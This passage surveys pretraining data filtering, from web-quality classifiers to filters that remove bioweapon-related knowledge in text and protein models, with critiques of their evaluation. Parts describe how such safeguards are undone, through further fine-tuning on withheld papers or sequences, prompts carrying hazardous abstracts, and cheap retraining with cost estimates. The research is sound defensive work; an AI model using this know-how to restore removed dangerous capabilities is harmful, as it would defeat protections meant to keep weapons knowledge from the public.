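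Three people rated each page, and their average agreement was 71%. That is not very high for a yes-or-no question, because raters who answered at random would agree at least half the time. Cohen's kappa therefore can't have been much above 0.4.

The developers then treated the majority vote on each page as correct and measured each filter's agreement with it by ROC-AUC, the probability that the filter scores a random good page above a random bad one. A filter that scored pages at random would get 50%. AskLLM agreed with people best, at about 82%, but the model trained on its selection had a Core score of only about 28.5, while several fastText filters produced models that scored above 31. The fastText filters that produced the highest- and lowest-scoring models agreed with people equally well, at about 73%.

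A filter's agreement with people also did not predict its results on most of the individual tests. Filters that agreed more with people seemed to do slightly better on StrategyQA and worse on SQuAD, both question-answering tests, but these relationships were weak. The developers suggest that people may choose pages that are too similar to one another.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. AskLLM's instructions closely resemble those for the human raters, with questions about harmful content and about help with writing letters, poems and emails, which may partly explain the agreement. ROC-AUC also covers the whole range of pages, whereas these filters kept only about the top 15%, so a filter could be excellent at telling junk from decent pages and still choose badly among the decent ones. The raters were also experts in AI, not in the subjects of the pages, and had to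 guess what would help a model, which even AI researchers can't predict well.

Still, the experiment is good evidence that a developer who wants higher test scores shouldn't choose a filter by its agreement with human readers. Training a small model on each filter's output is a more reliable test. In DCLM, ten datasets ranked nearly the same when used to train models with 1.4 billion parameters as with 6.9 billion (a correlation of 0.96). Agreement with experts does matter when filtering harmful content, because the goal is to remove what an expert would call dangerous.

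### Whose writing sets the standard

To train a classifier to recognise good writing, someone has to choose examples of it. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) argue in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that this choice favours the groups who wrote the examples. To study OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, they rebuilt it from its published description. They trained their version to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random Common Crawl pages, and it classified 92% of its test samples correctly.

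They then used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. These suit the purpose because the genre is the same everywhere and a school's location links its paper to census data. For 968 of the schools, they estimated how the average score varied with each feature of the school and its area while the others stayed the same:

- A paper in an entirely rural county would score about 7 points (out of 100) below one in an entirely urban county.
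- Every additional 17 percentage points of adults with a college degree went with 1 more point.
- A doubling of local home values also went with 1 more point, as did a quadrupling of the number of students.

Each of these effects is small, and together they explain only 14% of the variation between schools. Some of the gap may also come from the students' topics. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, articles on Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles on food, and each doubling in length added 9 points. The school comparison didn't adjust for topic or length, so it doesn't show whether wealthier students' articles scored higher because of how they were written or what they were about.

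Comparisons with other standards of quality are stronger evidence against the filter. Gururangan and colleagues scored 17,600 news articles and found no significant difference between reliable and unreliable outlets. In 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the examiners' marks barely correlated with the filter's scores (r = 0.12). The essay question mattered much more, with answers about whether advertisements exaggerate scoring 67 points above answers to the baseline question. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

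Gururangan and colleagues conclude that no single standard of quality suits every purpose and ask developers to explain and document the one they use. They did not train models on the filtered text, so they could not measure how much these preferences affect a finished model.

DCLM's experiments support part of this argument, since replacing GPT-3's examples with questions and answers changed the selection enough to raise the Core score by 3.5 points. They also suggest that a developer could reply that a filter trained on Reddit answers only has to produce a better model, whether or not the answers are good writing. But the new examples have their own bias. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a classifier with the same setup as DCLM's gave well-written, informative articles a 0% probability of being high quality. The likely reason is that news articles are common among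 the negative examples and rare among the positive ones, so the classifier learned to reject the format. GPT-3's filter gave professional news high scores, so the same article could pass one filter and fail the other.

A classifier can also pick up on length. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), the positive examples came from OpenOrca, another set of instructions, and were shorter than the web pages, so the classifier treated shortness as a sign of quality. The paper suggests that such filters help by removing the worst pages, and that the remaining pages don't especially resemble the positive examples. If so, a resemblance to Wikipedia or Reddit is mostly a side effect, and developers could avoid some of the bias by removing only the obvious junk. But DCLM got better results from keeping 10% of pages than from keeping 20%, which counts against this, at least for the amount of training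 its developers tested. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* also found that the best share to keep depends on the developer's computing power.

### What open corpora do now

FineWeb-Edu is still in use. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists it among the training data for a new language model, together with FineMath. FineMath's makers applied the same method to mathematics, training a classifier on a million graded pages to identify pages with clear logic and step-by-step solutions.

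Other developers have combined the two approaches. For *MiniCPM4* (2025), a model meant for phones and similar devices, the positive examples included pages that a language model had graded above 4, the instructions and Reddit answers from DCLM, real teaching materials, textbook-style text written by language models, and hand-picked web pages. MiniCPM4's developers point out that hand-picked examples are hard to verify, because the only real test is to filter a dataset with them and train a model on the result. They assumed that text that improves a model directly will also make a good example for a classifier, which gave them a quicker way to check their choices.

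*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model, replaces a single cut-off with selection within topics. A classifier sorts web pages into 24 topics, and a separate procedure decides how much of the training data each topic should get. Within each topic, the developers remove the worst 40% of pages and repeat the others up to seven times, with higher-scoring pages repeated more often. This is a form of reweighting in which the quality score sets each page's weight, from 0 to 7, whereas some other methods learn the weights from training. The advantage over FineWeb-Edu is that the quality score can't shrink a whole topic. A score biased against travel writing would affect only which travel pages are used and how often.

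*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a related approach for an open-weight model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection used separate curation methods for science, mathematics and code to preserve valuable text in those fields.

Repeating pages can work better than adding weaker ones. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), Fang, Pouransari and colleagues found that up to ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset can beat one pass over the ten-times-larger dataset it came from, if the developer adjusts the training settings. A strict cut-off therefore does less harm than the amount of discarded text suggests. Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered text eventually gave better results, but only after enough training for it to catch up, and ten passes may be too few for that.

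Fang and colleagues also found that pages with many copies in DCLM's data tend to be better than average. Each copy suggests that someone thought the page was worth reposting. Penedo and colleagues had seen something similar when they removed duplicates across all their snapshots at once. In one old snapshot, the 10% of text they kept trained a worse model than the text they removed, and contained more adverts and lists of keywords. One of the methods in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* therefore ranks each page by its classifier score or its number of copies, whichever gives the lower rank.

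Strict filters are harder to use for languages with less text on the web. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compared filters by training a one-billion-parameter model on 103 billion tokens from each selection. The top 10% of the Arabic pages had to be repeated ten times to provide enough text for the run. To find out what each classifier selected for, the paper also examined the 20 pages that rose furthest in its ranking compared with a baseline, and the 20 that fell furthest.

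## Removing hazardous biology: keywords, a classifier and taxonomic labels

A filter for hazardous knowledge has to agree with experts, unlike DCLM's quality filter, so someone with the right training must say which biology is hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford took this judgement from papers that other experts had already sorted. Software then filtered the training documents without anyone reading them one by one.

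*Deep Ignorance* focuses on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous questions, but a person who has the model's weights (its learned numbers) can remove those safeguards. Removing them helps an attacker much less if the model never learned the dangerous facts. Several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but had published few details. For example, Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, reported that OpenAI wrote that its open-weight model reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director and one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Goldman that the companies "are incredibly secretive".

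### One set of expert labels

The labels came from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Subject experts developed the 1,273 multiple-choice questions in its biology part. The benchmark is called a proxy because its questions cover knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless enough to publish. WMDP's makers also supplied 24,453 papers containing such knowledge and 66,360 papers on ordinary biology, all from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The whole benchmark, which also covers other subjects, cost over $200,000 to make.

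Even these labels were partly automatic. WMDP's makers assembled the ordinary papers by sampling from general biology and using keywords to exclude anything close to the hazardous topics. They have not published those keywords.

The hazardous papers include the sources of the exam questions, so a filter built from these papers should be especially good at removing what the exam covers. If the experts overlooked a dangerous topic when they chose the papers, the filter and the exam could both miss it, and the filtered model's score would look just as good.

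### From papers to keywords

O'Brien and colleagues turned the hazardous papers into a keyword list in three steps:

1. Llama 3.3 70B went through 15,231 of the papers and extracted technical terms that rarely occur in general text.
2. Llama then considered each term on its own and kept it only if it was relevant to biological risk.
3. The researchers dropped terms that are also common in ordinary biology. A term stayed only if hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers. They tried several values for this percentage on a separate set of documents and chose the best.

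The final list had 6,178 terms. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them, whereas C4's filter required only one match.

The list's recall of 98% and precision of 58% come from a test on papers from WMDP and rewritten versions of them. When the researchers added ordinary web pages, precision fell to 44% and recall stayed at 98%. These last two figures are hard to interpret because the list had already flagged all the added pages, so every harmless one counted as a false alarm and no hazardous one could be missed.

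The same data allow a better estimate. Llama labelled about 75,000 of the flagged web pages and classified about 8,500 of them as hazardous. Going by Llama's labels, roughly 89% of the list's flags on the web were wrong. Nobody labelled a sample of the web pages the list let through, so the number of hazardous pages it missed is unknown. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure their filters' accuracy on the actual training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work.

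### The classifier and its two cut-offs

To reduce the false alarms, the researchers trained a classifier to check the flagged documents. They fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to classification, on 198,184 labelled documents. About 74,000 of these came from WMDP and were mostly biology papers. Another 60,000 were web pages labelled by Llama.

The remaining 64,000 were added because nearly all the expert-labeled documents were scientific papers. A smaller Llama model produced them by rewriting papers as lectures, articles and exams. The rewrites expose the classifier to new styles but no new topics, since each one repeats the content of a paper the experts had already chosen.

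The classifier learned a mixture of two standards for what is hazardous. One was the experts' judgement, which entered the process once, through the papers. The other was Llama's interpretation of its instructions, which were to treat borderline documents as hazardous and to lean towards doing the same for technical text about COVID.

The classifier gives each document a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be hazardous. It divides long documents into chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above the cut-off. Longer documents are therefore more likely to be removed, as they were in C4.

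O'Brien and colleagues tried two classifier cut-offs on the pretraining data and the annealing data, which are the last 50 billion tokens of training. Half of the annealing data was web pages, and the other half was academic papers, Wikipedia articles, instructions and similar material. The keyword list alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. With the classifier at a cut-off of 0.5, these shares fell to 0.94% and 2.02%. A cut-off of 0.0105 removed 4.96% of the annealing documents.

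At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labeled about 11% of the list's flags in the pretraining data as hazardous, the same share as Llama had. This is expected because the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels.

The researchers used a cut-off of 0.0105 for their main experiments, which removes a flagged document even if the classifier gives it an almost 99% probability of being harmless. The only reason they give for the choice is that it removed about 5% of the annealing data, and they say they limited tuning to avoid overfitting the filter to the test. They had no target for recall or false alarms, but they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. A cut-off this low makes sense only if missing a hazardous document is far worse than losing a harmless one.

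Samples of the removed documents include harmless ones. A random pair from Wikipedia included an article about a college basketball tournament cut short by COVID, and a pair from the web included a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave. The filter also removed a request for advice on protecting computer code from being copied, from a question-and-answer site, and a French translation exercise that mentioned drought monitoring, from a set of instructions. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the classifier misclassified translations because it was trained only on English text. They conclude that their filters probably have high false-positive rates.

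Building and running both filtering stages on all the data took 0.83% of the arithmetic operations needed to train the model, and half of that went on rewriting the papers. Filtering took a larger share of chip time: about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is 18% of the 15,632 chip-hours for a training run. This share is probably higher because the keyword search runs on ordinary processors and leaves the H100s idle.

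### An exam that models can pass by guessing

To find out what the filtered models had learned, the researchers gave them WMDP's biology questions. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score 25%. But always picking the longest answer scores 46%, because the correct answer tends to be longer and more detailed.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the problem by giving three other language models the answer choices without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%. All three were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions (32%). The researchers set those aside and kept the other 868 as a harder multiple-choice test.

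They also made a second test in which the model can't compare the options, because the software presents the question with one answer at a time. The software records the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusted for the answer's length, and counts the answer with the highest result as the model's choice. This method can't work for questions with answers like "all of the above", so only 1,076 questions remained.

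Including the 405 discarded questions would have made the filter look less effective. On those questions, the unfiltered model scored 73% and the two main filtered models scored 49% and 57%, far above chance, although filtering was meant to leave them with little knowledge of the subject. On the other 868 questions, the filtered models scored about 34%.

Filtering might also have removed so many exam-style documents that the models did badly because they were unfamiliar with the format. To check this, the researchers gave an unfiltered and a filtered model nearly 100,000 extra multiple-choice questions on general subjects. Both improved by about 2 points, so the gap between them remained.

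### What the filtered models knew

The researchers trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. The web pages came from DCLM, so they had already passed its quality classifier. The table shows the results for each combination of filters. "Both stages" means the keyword list followed by the classifier. Random guessing would score 25% in both hazard columns.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Hazard test, options visible | Hazard test, one answer at a time | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
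|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

Every filter lowered the models' scores to about chance on the second test and roughly halfway to chance on the first. The differences between the filters are too small to rank them, because a score near 35% on 868 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

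General ability barely changed. The two models with both stages in annealing had the best averages, higher than the unfiltered model's, but this is weak evidence that filtering helps because most of the gain came from LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores also rose by 8 to 10 points after the extra training on multiple-choice questions, so they seem to shift easily for reasons unrelated to biology.

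The MMLU score fell by 1.7 points when keywords alone filtered both pretraining and annealing data, but by only 0.1 when keywords filtered the pretraining data and the keyword list and classifier together filtered the annealing data. For the second model, the researchers also replaced the removed text differently, using documents that the list had flagged and the classifier had cleared, so the model still saw plenty of science. This may have preserved its score as much as the classifier's better precision did.

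In their blog post about the project, O'Brien and colleagues write that they were surprised that removing so much text did so little harm, and that they now worry more about removing too little. That conclusion is reasonable for these tests, which are so broad that losing basketball reports and oil prices would hardly affect the scores. It would be useful to know whether the 0.5 cut-off works equally well, since it removed only about a ninth as many pretraining documents as the keyword list. The researchers released a model trained with that cut-off but left it out of this comparison.

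The models were also weak by the standards of 2025. The unfiltered one scored 53% on the full set of biology questions, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size trained on far more text. A stronger model might infer more of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. WMDP also tests only factual knowledge, so a model with a low score might still be able to help someone plan or carry out laboratory work.

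### Undoing the filter

Filtering was more durable than the alternatives the researchers tested. One was circuit breaking, extra training after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing when a forbidden topic comes up. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice test, but it failed when the researchers trained the model further on Wikipedia text unrelated to hazardous biology. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change.

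O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models directly on WMDP's hazardous papers, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. All the models improved, but the filtered ones still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking lost its effect after a small part of this training. The researchers call the filtered models "tamper-resistant" rather than "robust" because they expect that enough good data would eventually restore the knowledge.

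Their run was short by industry standards, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to do 100 steps could do thousands more at little extra cost. They think it would be harder to obtain a good collection of hazardous papers, given what WMDP cost to make. This makes the expert labels sensitive, since a model trained on the papers used to build a filter would learn what the filter was meant to remove. The researchers did not release the documents their filters removed.

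A simpler way around the filter is to put the information in the prompt. To test this, the researchers had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored near chance. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model, because they could still use facts they had not learned in training.

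This matters more as models gain web search. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the text without the model, so the model may add little. That seems too optimistic for technical papers, because a model that can explain a paper to a beginner provides help that a search engine doesn't. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences worked against further training followed by a prompt with the abstract.

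The researchers also tried adding false information as well as removing hazardous text. They had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with deliberate errors, then mixed the results into the annealing data. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the hazard tests. The researchers suspect that even incorrect text about biology familiarised the models with the subject and made it easier for them to guess.

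Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested how easily they could make 1.7-billion-parameter models, which other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, comply with harmful requests. Compared with an unfiltered model, the filtered one was only slightly harder to corrupt through further training and much easier to corrupt with a prompt full of bad examples. They argue that precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can remove, while rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime needs no special knowledge. Their evidence comes from small models.

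### Filtering by taxonomic label

Biological sequences often come with a reliable label for their subject, whereas a developer has to infer a web page's subject from its words. Protein databases record which organism each protein comes from, so a developer can remove every protein from a chosen group of viruses. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include animals, plants and fungi). ESM3-open's developers excluded a large set of viral proteins.

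Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested how well such rules work. Protein language models learn from proteins written as strings of letters, with one letter for each amino acid. During training, the software hides some letters and the model predicts them. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of an existing model called ESM-2. Each one trained on about 315 billion tokens, either with no filter or with one of four rules:

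- Tier 0 removes all viral proteins and also their close relatives from other organisms.
- Tier 1 removes all viral proteins.
- Tier 2 removes proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes.
- Tier 3 removes only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

(At 3 billion parameters they trained only the unfiltered model and tiers 0 and 1.)

On average, the filters worked as intended. All the filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at predicting hidden amino acids in viral proteins, but about as good on other proteins. The gap on viral proteins grew with model size, because larger models gain more from training on viral data.

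A harder task was to predict how mutations affect a protein. Maiwald and colleagues scored the models by how well their ranking of mutations matched laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Filtering lowered the score for viral proteins by 0.124 at 3 billion parameters, but had no statistically significant effect on this task below 650 million.

These averages combine very different results for different viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the loss in performance, and the unfiltered models had handled them best. In the mutation test at 3 billion parameters, this was the only family where the researchers could be confident of any loss. For the family that includes influenza, the score fell by only 0.018. A developer mainly worried about a new strain of flu would get little benefit from this filter, at least on this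 test and with models of this size.

Broader rules brought diminishing returns. For the 650-million-parameter model, tier 3 removed 0.11% of the training entries and tier 0 removed 4.8%, or 42 times as many. But tier 0 raised that model's prediction error on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much as tier 3 did.

Filtering by taxonomic label still requires an expert. Maiwald and colleagues corrected some of the classifications by hand, and someone has to decide which viruses belong on the list. That decision matters because removing one viral family had little effect on what the models learned about others. The rule therefore leaves the models' knowledge of harmless families mostly intact, but it gives almost no protection against a dangerous family that the expert left off the list.

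The protection was also cheap to remove. The researchers trained the filtered models on the withheld sequences until these models predicted hidden letters in viral proteins as well as the unfiltered models did. The table gives the computation this took, in exaFLOPs (each a billion billion arithmetic operations), for one group of viral proteins on which performance was relatively slow to recover. It also gives the approximate cost at the researchers' price of $4 per H100 chip-hour.

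| Model size | Computation to recover | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–$1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–$15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–$79 |

The two smallest models had recovered by the first check. Recovering the ability to predict mutation effects took even less retraining, and the retraining only slightly reduced the models' performance on non-viral proteins. The researchers suggest that the amount of retraining needed could become a real obstacle for much larger models, since it rises with size. They trained each configuration only once, so the exact trend is uncertain.

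These figures don't include the effort of finding the withheld data, but for proteins that effort is small because most of the sequences are public. Taxonomic labels reduce it further, since anyone can use the developer's filtering rule to select exactly the sequences it removed.

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate the cost of undoing the text filter in *Deep Ignorance*. They put one of that paper's 10,000-step training runs at about $50 and describe the safeguard as reversible for under $100. That description is slightly overstated, because the filtered models were still behind after that run. But the estimate shows that computing power is a weak barrier in both cases. The text filter's main advantage is that hazardous papers are harder to collect than labelled proteins.

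### Is filtering too blunt for dual-use science?

Much of virology is dual-use, which means that the same facts can help someone develop a vaccine or make a virus more dangerous. A serious objection to filtering is that it may not be able to make a model safe enough without sacrificing too much of its usefulness. If a filter removes only text that is directly about weapons, a capable model can work out what was removed from neighbouring biology or look it up. Removing the neighbouring biology too makes the model much less useful to scientists who have good reasons to ask.

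O'Brien and colleagues can reply that their models lost much of their proxy knowledge while their scores on high-school and college biology changed little. They expect better classifiers to remove far fewer harmless documents, and they see this as an ordinary engineering problem. The share of documents removed fell from 8.42% with the keyword list to 0.94% with the 0.5 cut-off, which suggests that there is plenty of room for improvement, although removing fewer documents would help only if the model's proxy knowledge stayed as low.

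The researchers left virology and medical genetics out of the biology they wanted to preserve, because those subjects overlap too much with the hazardous questions. This was a sensible way to separate the two measurements, but it means the biology tests don't show how much the filtering hurts virologists, who are most likely to lose something. A model that does well in college biology can still be a poor assistant in a vaccine laboratory.

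Their other answer is to give some users more access than others. A filtered model can use information in its prompt, which is the weakness that the abstracts exposed. A company that runs the model itself could therefore connect it to a database of dual-use papers for researchers it trusts and withhold the database from everyone else. A company could also make a second version of the model for registered scientists by training it on the removed documents. The protein experiments suggest that this would be cheap and work well. After further training on laboratory measurements, the largest recovered model predicted mutation effects almost exactly as well as the unfiltered one.

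Neither arrangement works for open-weight models, which most need the filter. Their developers can't control who downloads them or what text a user puts in the prompt, so they have to make one filtering decision for vaccine researchers and everyone else.

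## Comparing automated reviewers: Anthropic's weapons-content classifiers and token-level filtering

After deciding what to remove, a developer has to choose software to find it. O'Brien and colleagues used a keyword list followed by a classifier. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared several designs. The design that scored best on their test documents made the filter worse when they added it.

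### Five ways to find weapons content

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from pretraining data. They tested five kinds of automated reviewer, which differ greatly in cost:

- A fine-tuned classifier. The researchers trained a small language model on documents labelled harmful or harmless. It was much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, itself one of Anthropic's smaller models.
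- An instructed model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which costs far more to run, flagged any document that broke a "constitution", meaning a written set of rules about CBRN content. Another version used a constitution that focused on a different aspect of the subject.
- A comparison of two models' losses. One model specialises in harmful CBRN text and the other doesn't. If the specialist predicts a document much better than the ordinary model does, the document probably resembles the text it specialises in. The researchers made specialists by fine-tuning a model on harmful documents and by putting such documents in a model's prompt. This method also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it was expensive too.
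- A word-pair classifier. This was fastText, the simple classifier that DCLM's developers chose for quality filtering. It costs orders of magnitude less than the small language model.
- Name matching. The researchers compiled a list of names connected with CBRN weapons and scored each document by how densely they occurred in it. This was the cheapest method.

Each method leaves people with a different job: supplying labelled examples, writing the constitution or compiling the list of names.

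The researchers had no documents that they knew to be harmful or harmless for comparing the methods, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A version of Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, the weapons-knowledge exam that O'Brien and colleagues also used.

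The instructed model had the highest F1 on these synthetic documents (0.96), followed by the fine-tuned classifier (0.94). The researchers did not test name matching here because they had designed it to catch only some kinds of harmful content.

### The best test score and the worst filter

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues had the small fine-tuned classifier score every document. They also tried combining it with name matching, and adding the instructed model as a second step.

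They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Both models in a pair saw the same number of documents, because the researchers built the filtered set from a larger pool. They used WMDP's multiple-choice questions to measure harmful knowledge, and tests of science, mathematics, code and prose to measure the capabilities they wanted to keep.

The fine-tuned classifier alone lowered the score on the harmful questions. Adding the names gave no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents that contained them. Adding the instructed model removed the benefit, and the model trained on that data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained with no filter.

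The "slightly better" result is probably noise, since a filter that removes weapons content has no obvious way to teach a model about weapons. If the instructed model reviewed only documents that the small classifier had flagged, which its cost makes likely, it could only put documents back into the training data. The benefit would then have been lost because the instructed model cleared many of the documents that taught the trained model the most.

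Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A synthetic document answers one exam question in clear prose, while a real page might have two relevant paragraphs within a long history of a chemical plant, or a table with no explanation. They also suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt, but that a model trained on labelled examples can learn distinctions that nobody wrote down. Sebastiani had made much the same argument for preferring classifiers to hand-written rules.

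The test may also have favoured the instructed model because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or a version of it, wrote the documents that Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged. A model may sort its own clear answers more easily than text from other sources.

Even if the test documents are realistic, a classifier with a high F1 on a small test set can perform poorly on the web, where harmful pages are rare. Suppose a classifier catches 96% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones (invented numbers). On a test set that is half harmful, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.96. In a million web pages of which 1,000 are harmful, it flags 960 harmful pages and 39,960 harmless ones. Recall is still 96%, but precision falls to 2.3% and F1 to below 0.05. A 0.02 difference in F1 between two methods on the test set therefore gives almost no information about which will make the better filter.

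### How 2.9 points become 33%

Chen and colleagues chose the fine-tuned classifier alone and tried several cut-offs. They highlight the results at 0.939, where the score on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% relative reduction, because they count only the part of each score above the 25% that random guessing would give:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

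The filtered model lost 33% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, a drop of 2.9 percentage points. Adjusting for guessing is reasonable, but a reader who sees only "33%" could easily imagine a much larger drop.

The drop is probably real, because it is several times the margin of ±0.4 points that the researchers give for each score. The percentage reduction is less certain, because it divides one small number by another. If the margin is a standard error, the true reduction could be from about 22% to 44%.

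The starting score was also only 8.7 points better than guessing, so the model had little dangerous knowledge to lose. The experiment therefore can't show how much the same filter would remove from a much stronger model.

The researchers expected an overly strict filter to lower scores most in ordinary chemistry and biology, but at a cut-off of 0.939 they found no significant drop in test scores for those or any other harmless subject. The mathematics results were noisy, with some cut-offs lowering the score and others raising it. The researchers could see the results for every cut-off before highlighting one, so the balance at 0.939 may look a little better than it would in a fresh run.

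Staff also read samples of the documents the classifier had flagged and found that these matched the content they wanted to remove. This checks the classifier's precision but not its recall, because the flagged samples exclude any harmful documents it missed. To estimate how many it missed, someone would have to read a sample of the documents that passed.

Without that check, it is unclear why two thirds of the advantage over guessing survived the filter. The classifier may have missed some weapons documents, in which case a better one would help. A model may also be able to work out some of the answers from ordinary science, in which case a better classifier would make little difference.

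Anthropic has since called filtering "a blunt instrument", because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document is often too large a unit to filter by. A news report about a flood may contain one sentence on how to treat cholera, and a document filter has to either keep that sentence or remove the whole report. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead.

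Short passages in training data may affect what a model learns. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on English documents, but it picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them.

Rathi and Radford couldn't train models large enough to have measurable dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a proxy and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. Their definition of medicine included symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology, virology and medical genetics, but not psychiatry, public health, pregnancy or cosmetic surgery. They based it mostly on the topics in the medical exams they later gave the models, so the filter and the test shared a definition, as in *Deep Ignorance*.

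Labelling documents is fairly easy, but nobody had a large collection of text with a medical or non-medical label on every token. Rathi and Radford produced one from the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google:

1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. One feature responded to references to health in general, and another to research on a drug called Galafold.
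2. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the description was medical. Rathi and Radford dropped features whose descriptions fitted poorly, which left 600.
3. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly (four standard deviations above their average). Requiring two features reduced mistakes on neighbouring subjects such as biochemistry.
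4. They extended the label to an adjacent token if any of the 600 features responded to it at all, and repeated this until nothing changed. This step lets the filter catch the whole phrase "insert the catheter" instead of only "catheter".

No medical expert labelled any text in this procedure. People wrote the definition of medicine and chose the settings, mostly by looking at the resulting labels.

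Rathi and Radford used these labels to train a smaller, cheaper classifier on 8.2 million tokens, as Hugging Face had done with Llama's grades. The classifier needs the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" could appear in an article on influenza or on computer security. They therefore combined two language models, one that processes text from left to right and one from right to left, and trained a simple classifier on their internal representations.

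The classifier reached an F1 of 0.894 on web documents with two models of 224 million parameters each, and 0.880 with two models of 61 million parameters each. ModernBERT-large, the larger general-purpose model on which O'Brien and colleagues based their classifier, reached 0.812 when Rathi and Radford used it in the same way.

For comparison, Rathi and Radford trained a classifier for whole documents, using labels from Claude Sonnet 4. It had an F1 of 0.941. Both figures measure agreement with automatic labels, and Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the token labels have systematic errors.

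The classifiers' output shows why it matters whether a filter removes tokens or whole documents. Only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens, and about 40% had some but were no more than a tenth medical. A document filter would leave most of that scattered material in place. It would also remove a lot of non-medical text, because only half of the tokens in the documents it flagged were medical.

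### What the models lost

Rathi and Radford filtered tokens in two ways. With masking, the model still reads a medical token as context but isn't trained to predict it. With removal, the token is also replaced with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Removal leaves gaps in the text but gives the model less medical content to learn from.

To measure the effect, they worked out how much computation an unfiltered model would need to become equally good at predicting medical text:

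slowdown = computation used for the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens gave a more than 7,000-fold slowdown, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents. That means the token-filtered model was only as good at medical text as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. The slowdown grew with model size for both methods.

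The figure of 7,000 is less precise than it sounds, because it seems to depend on extending the trend line below the smallest unfiltered model in the series. Computation in this series rises roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so the smallest model, with 61 million parameters, used about 1/900 as much as the largest, and 1/7,000 is well below that. The figure of 30 doesn't depend on extending the line.

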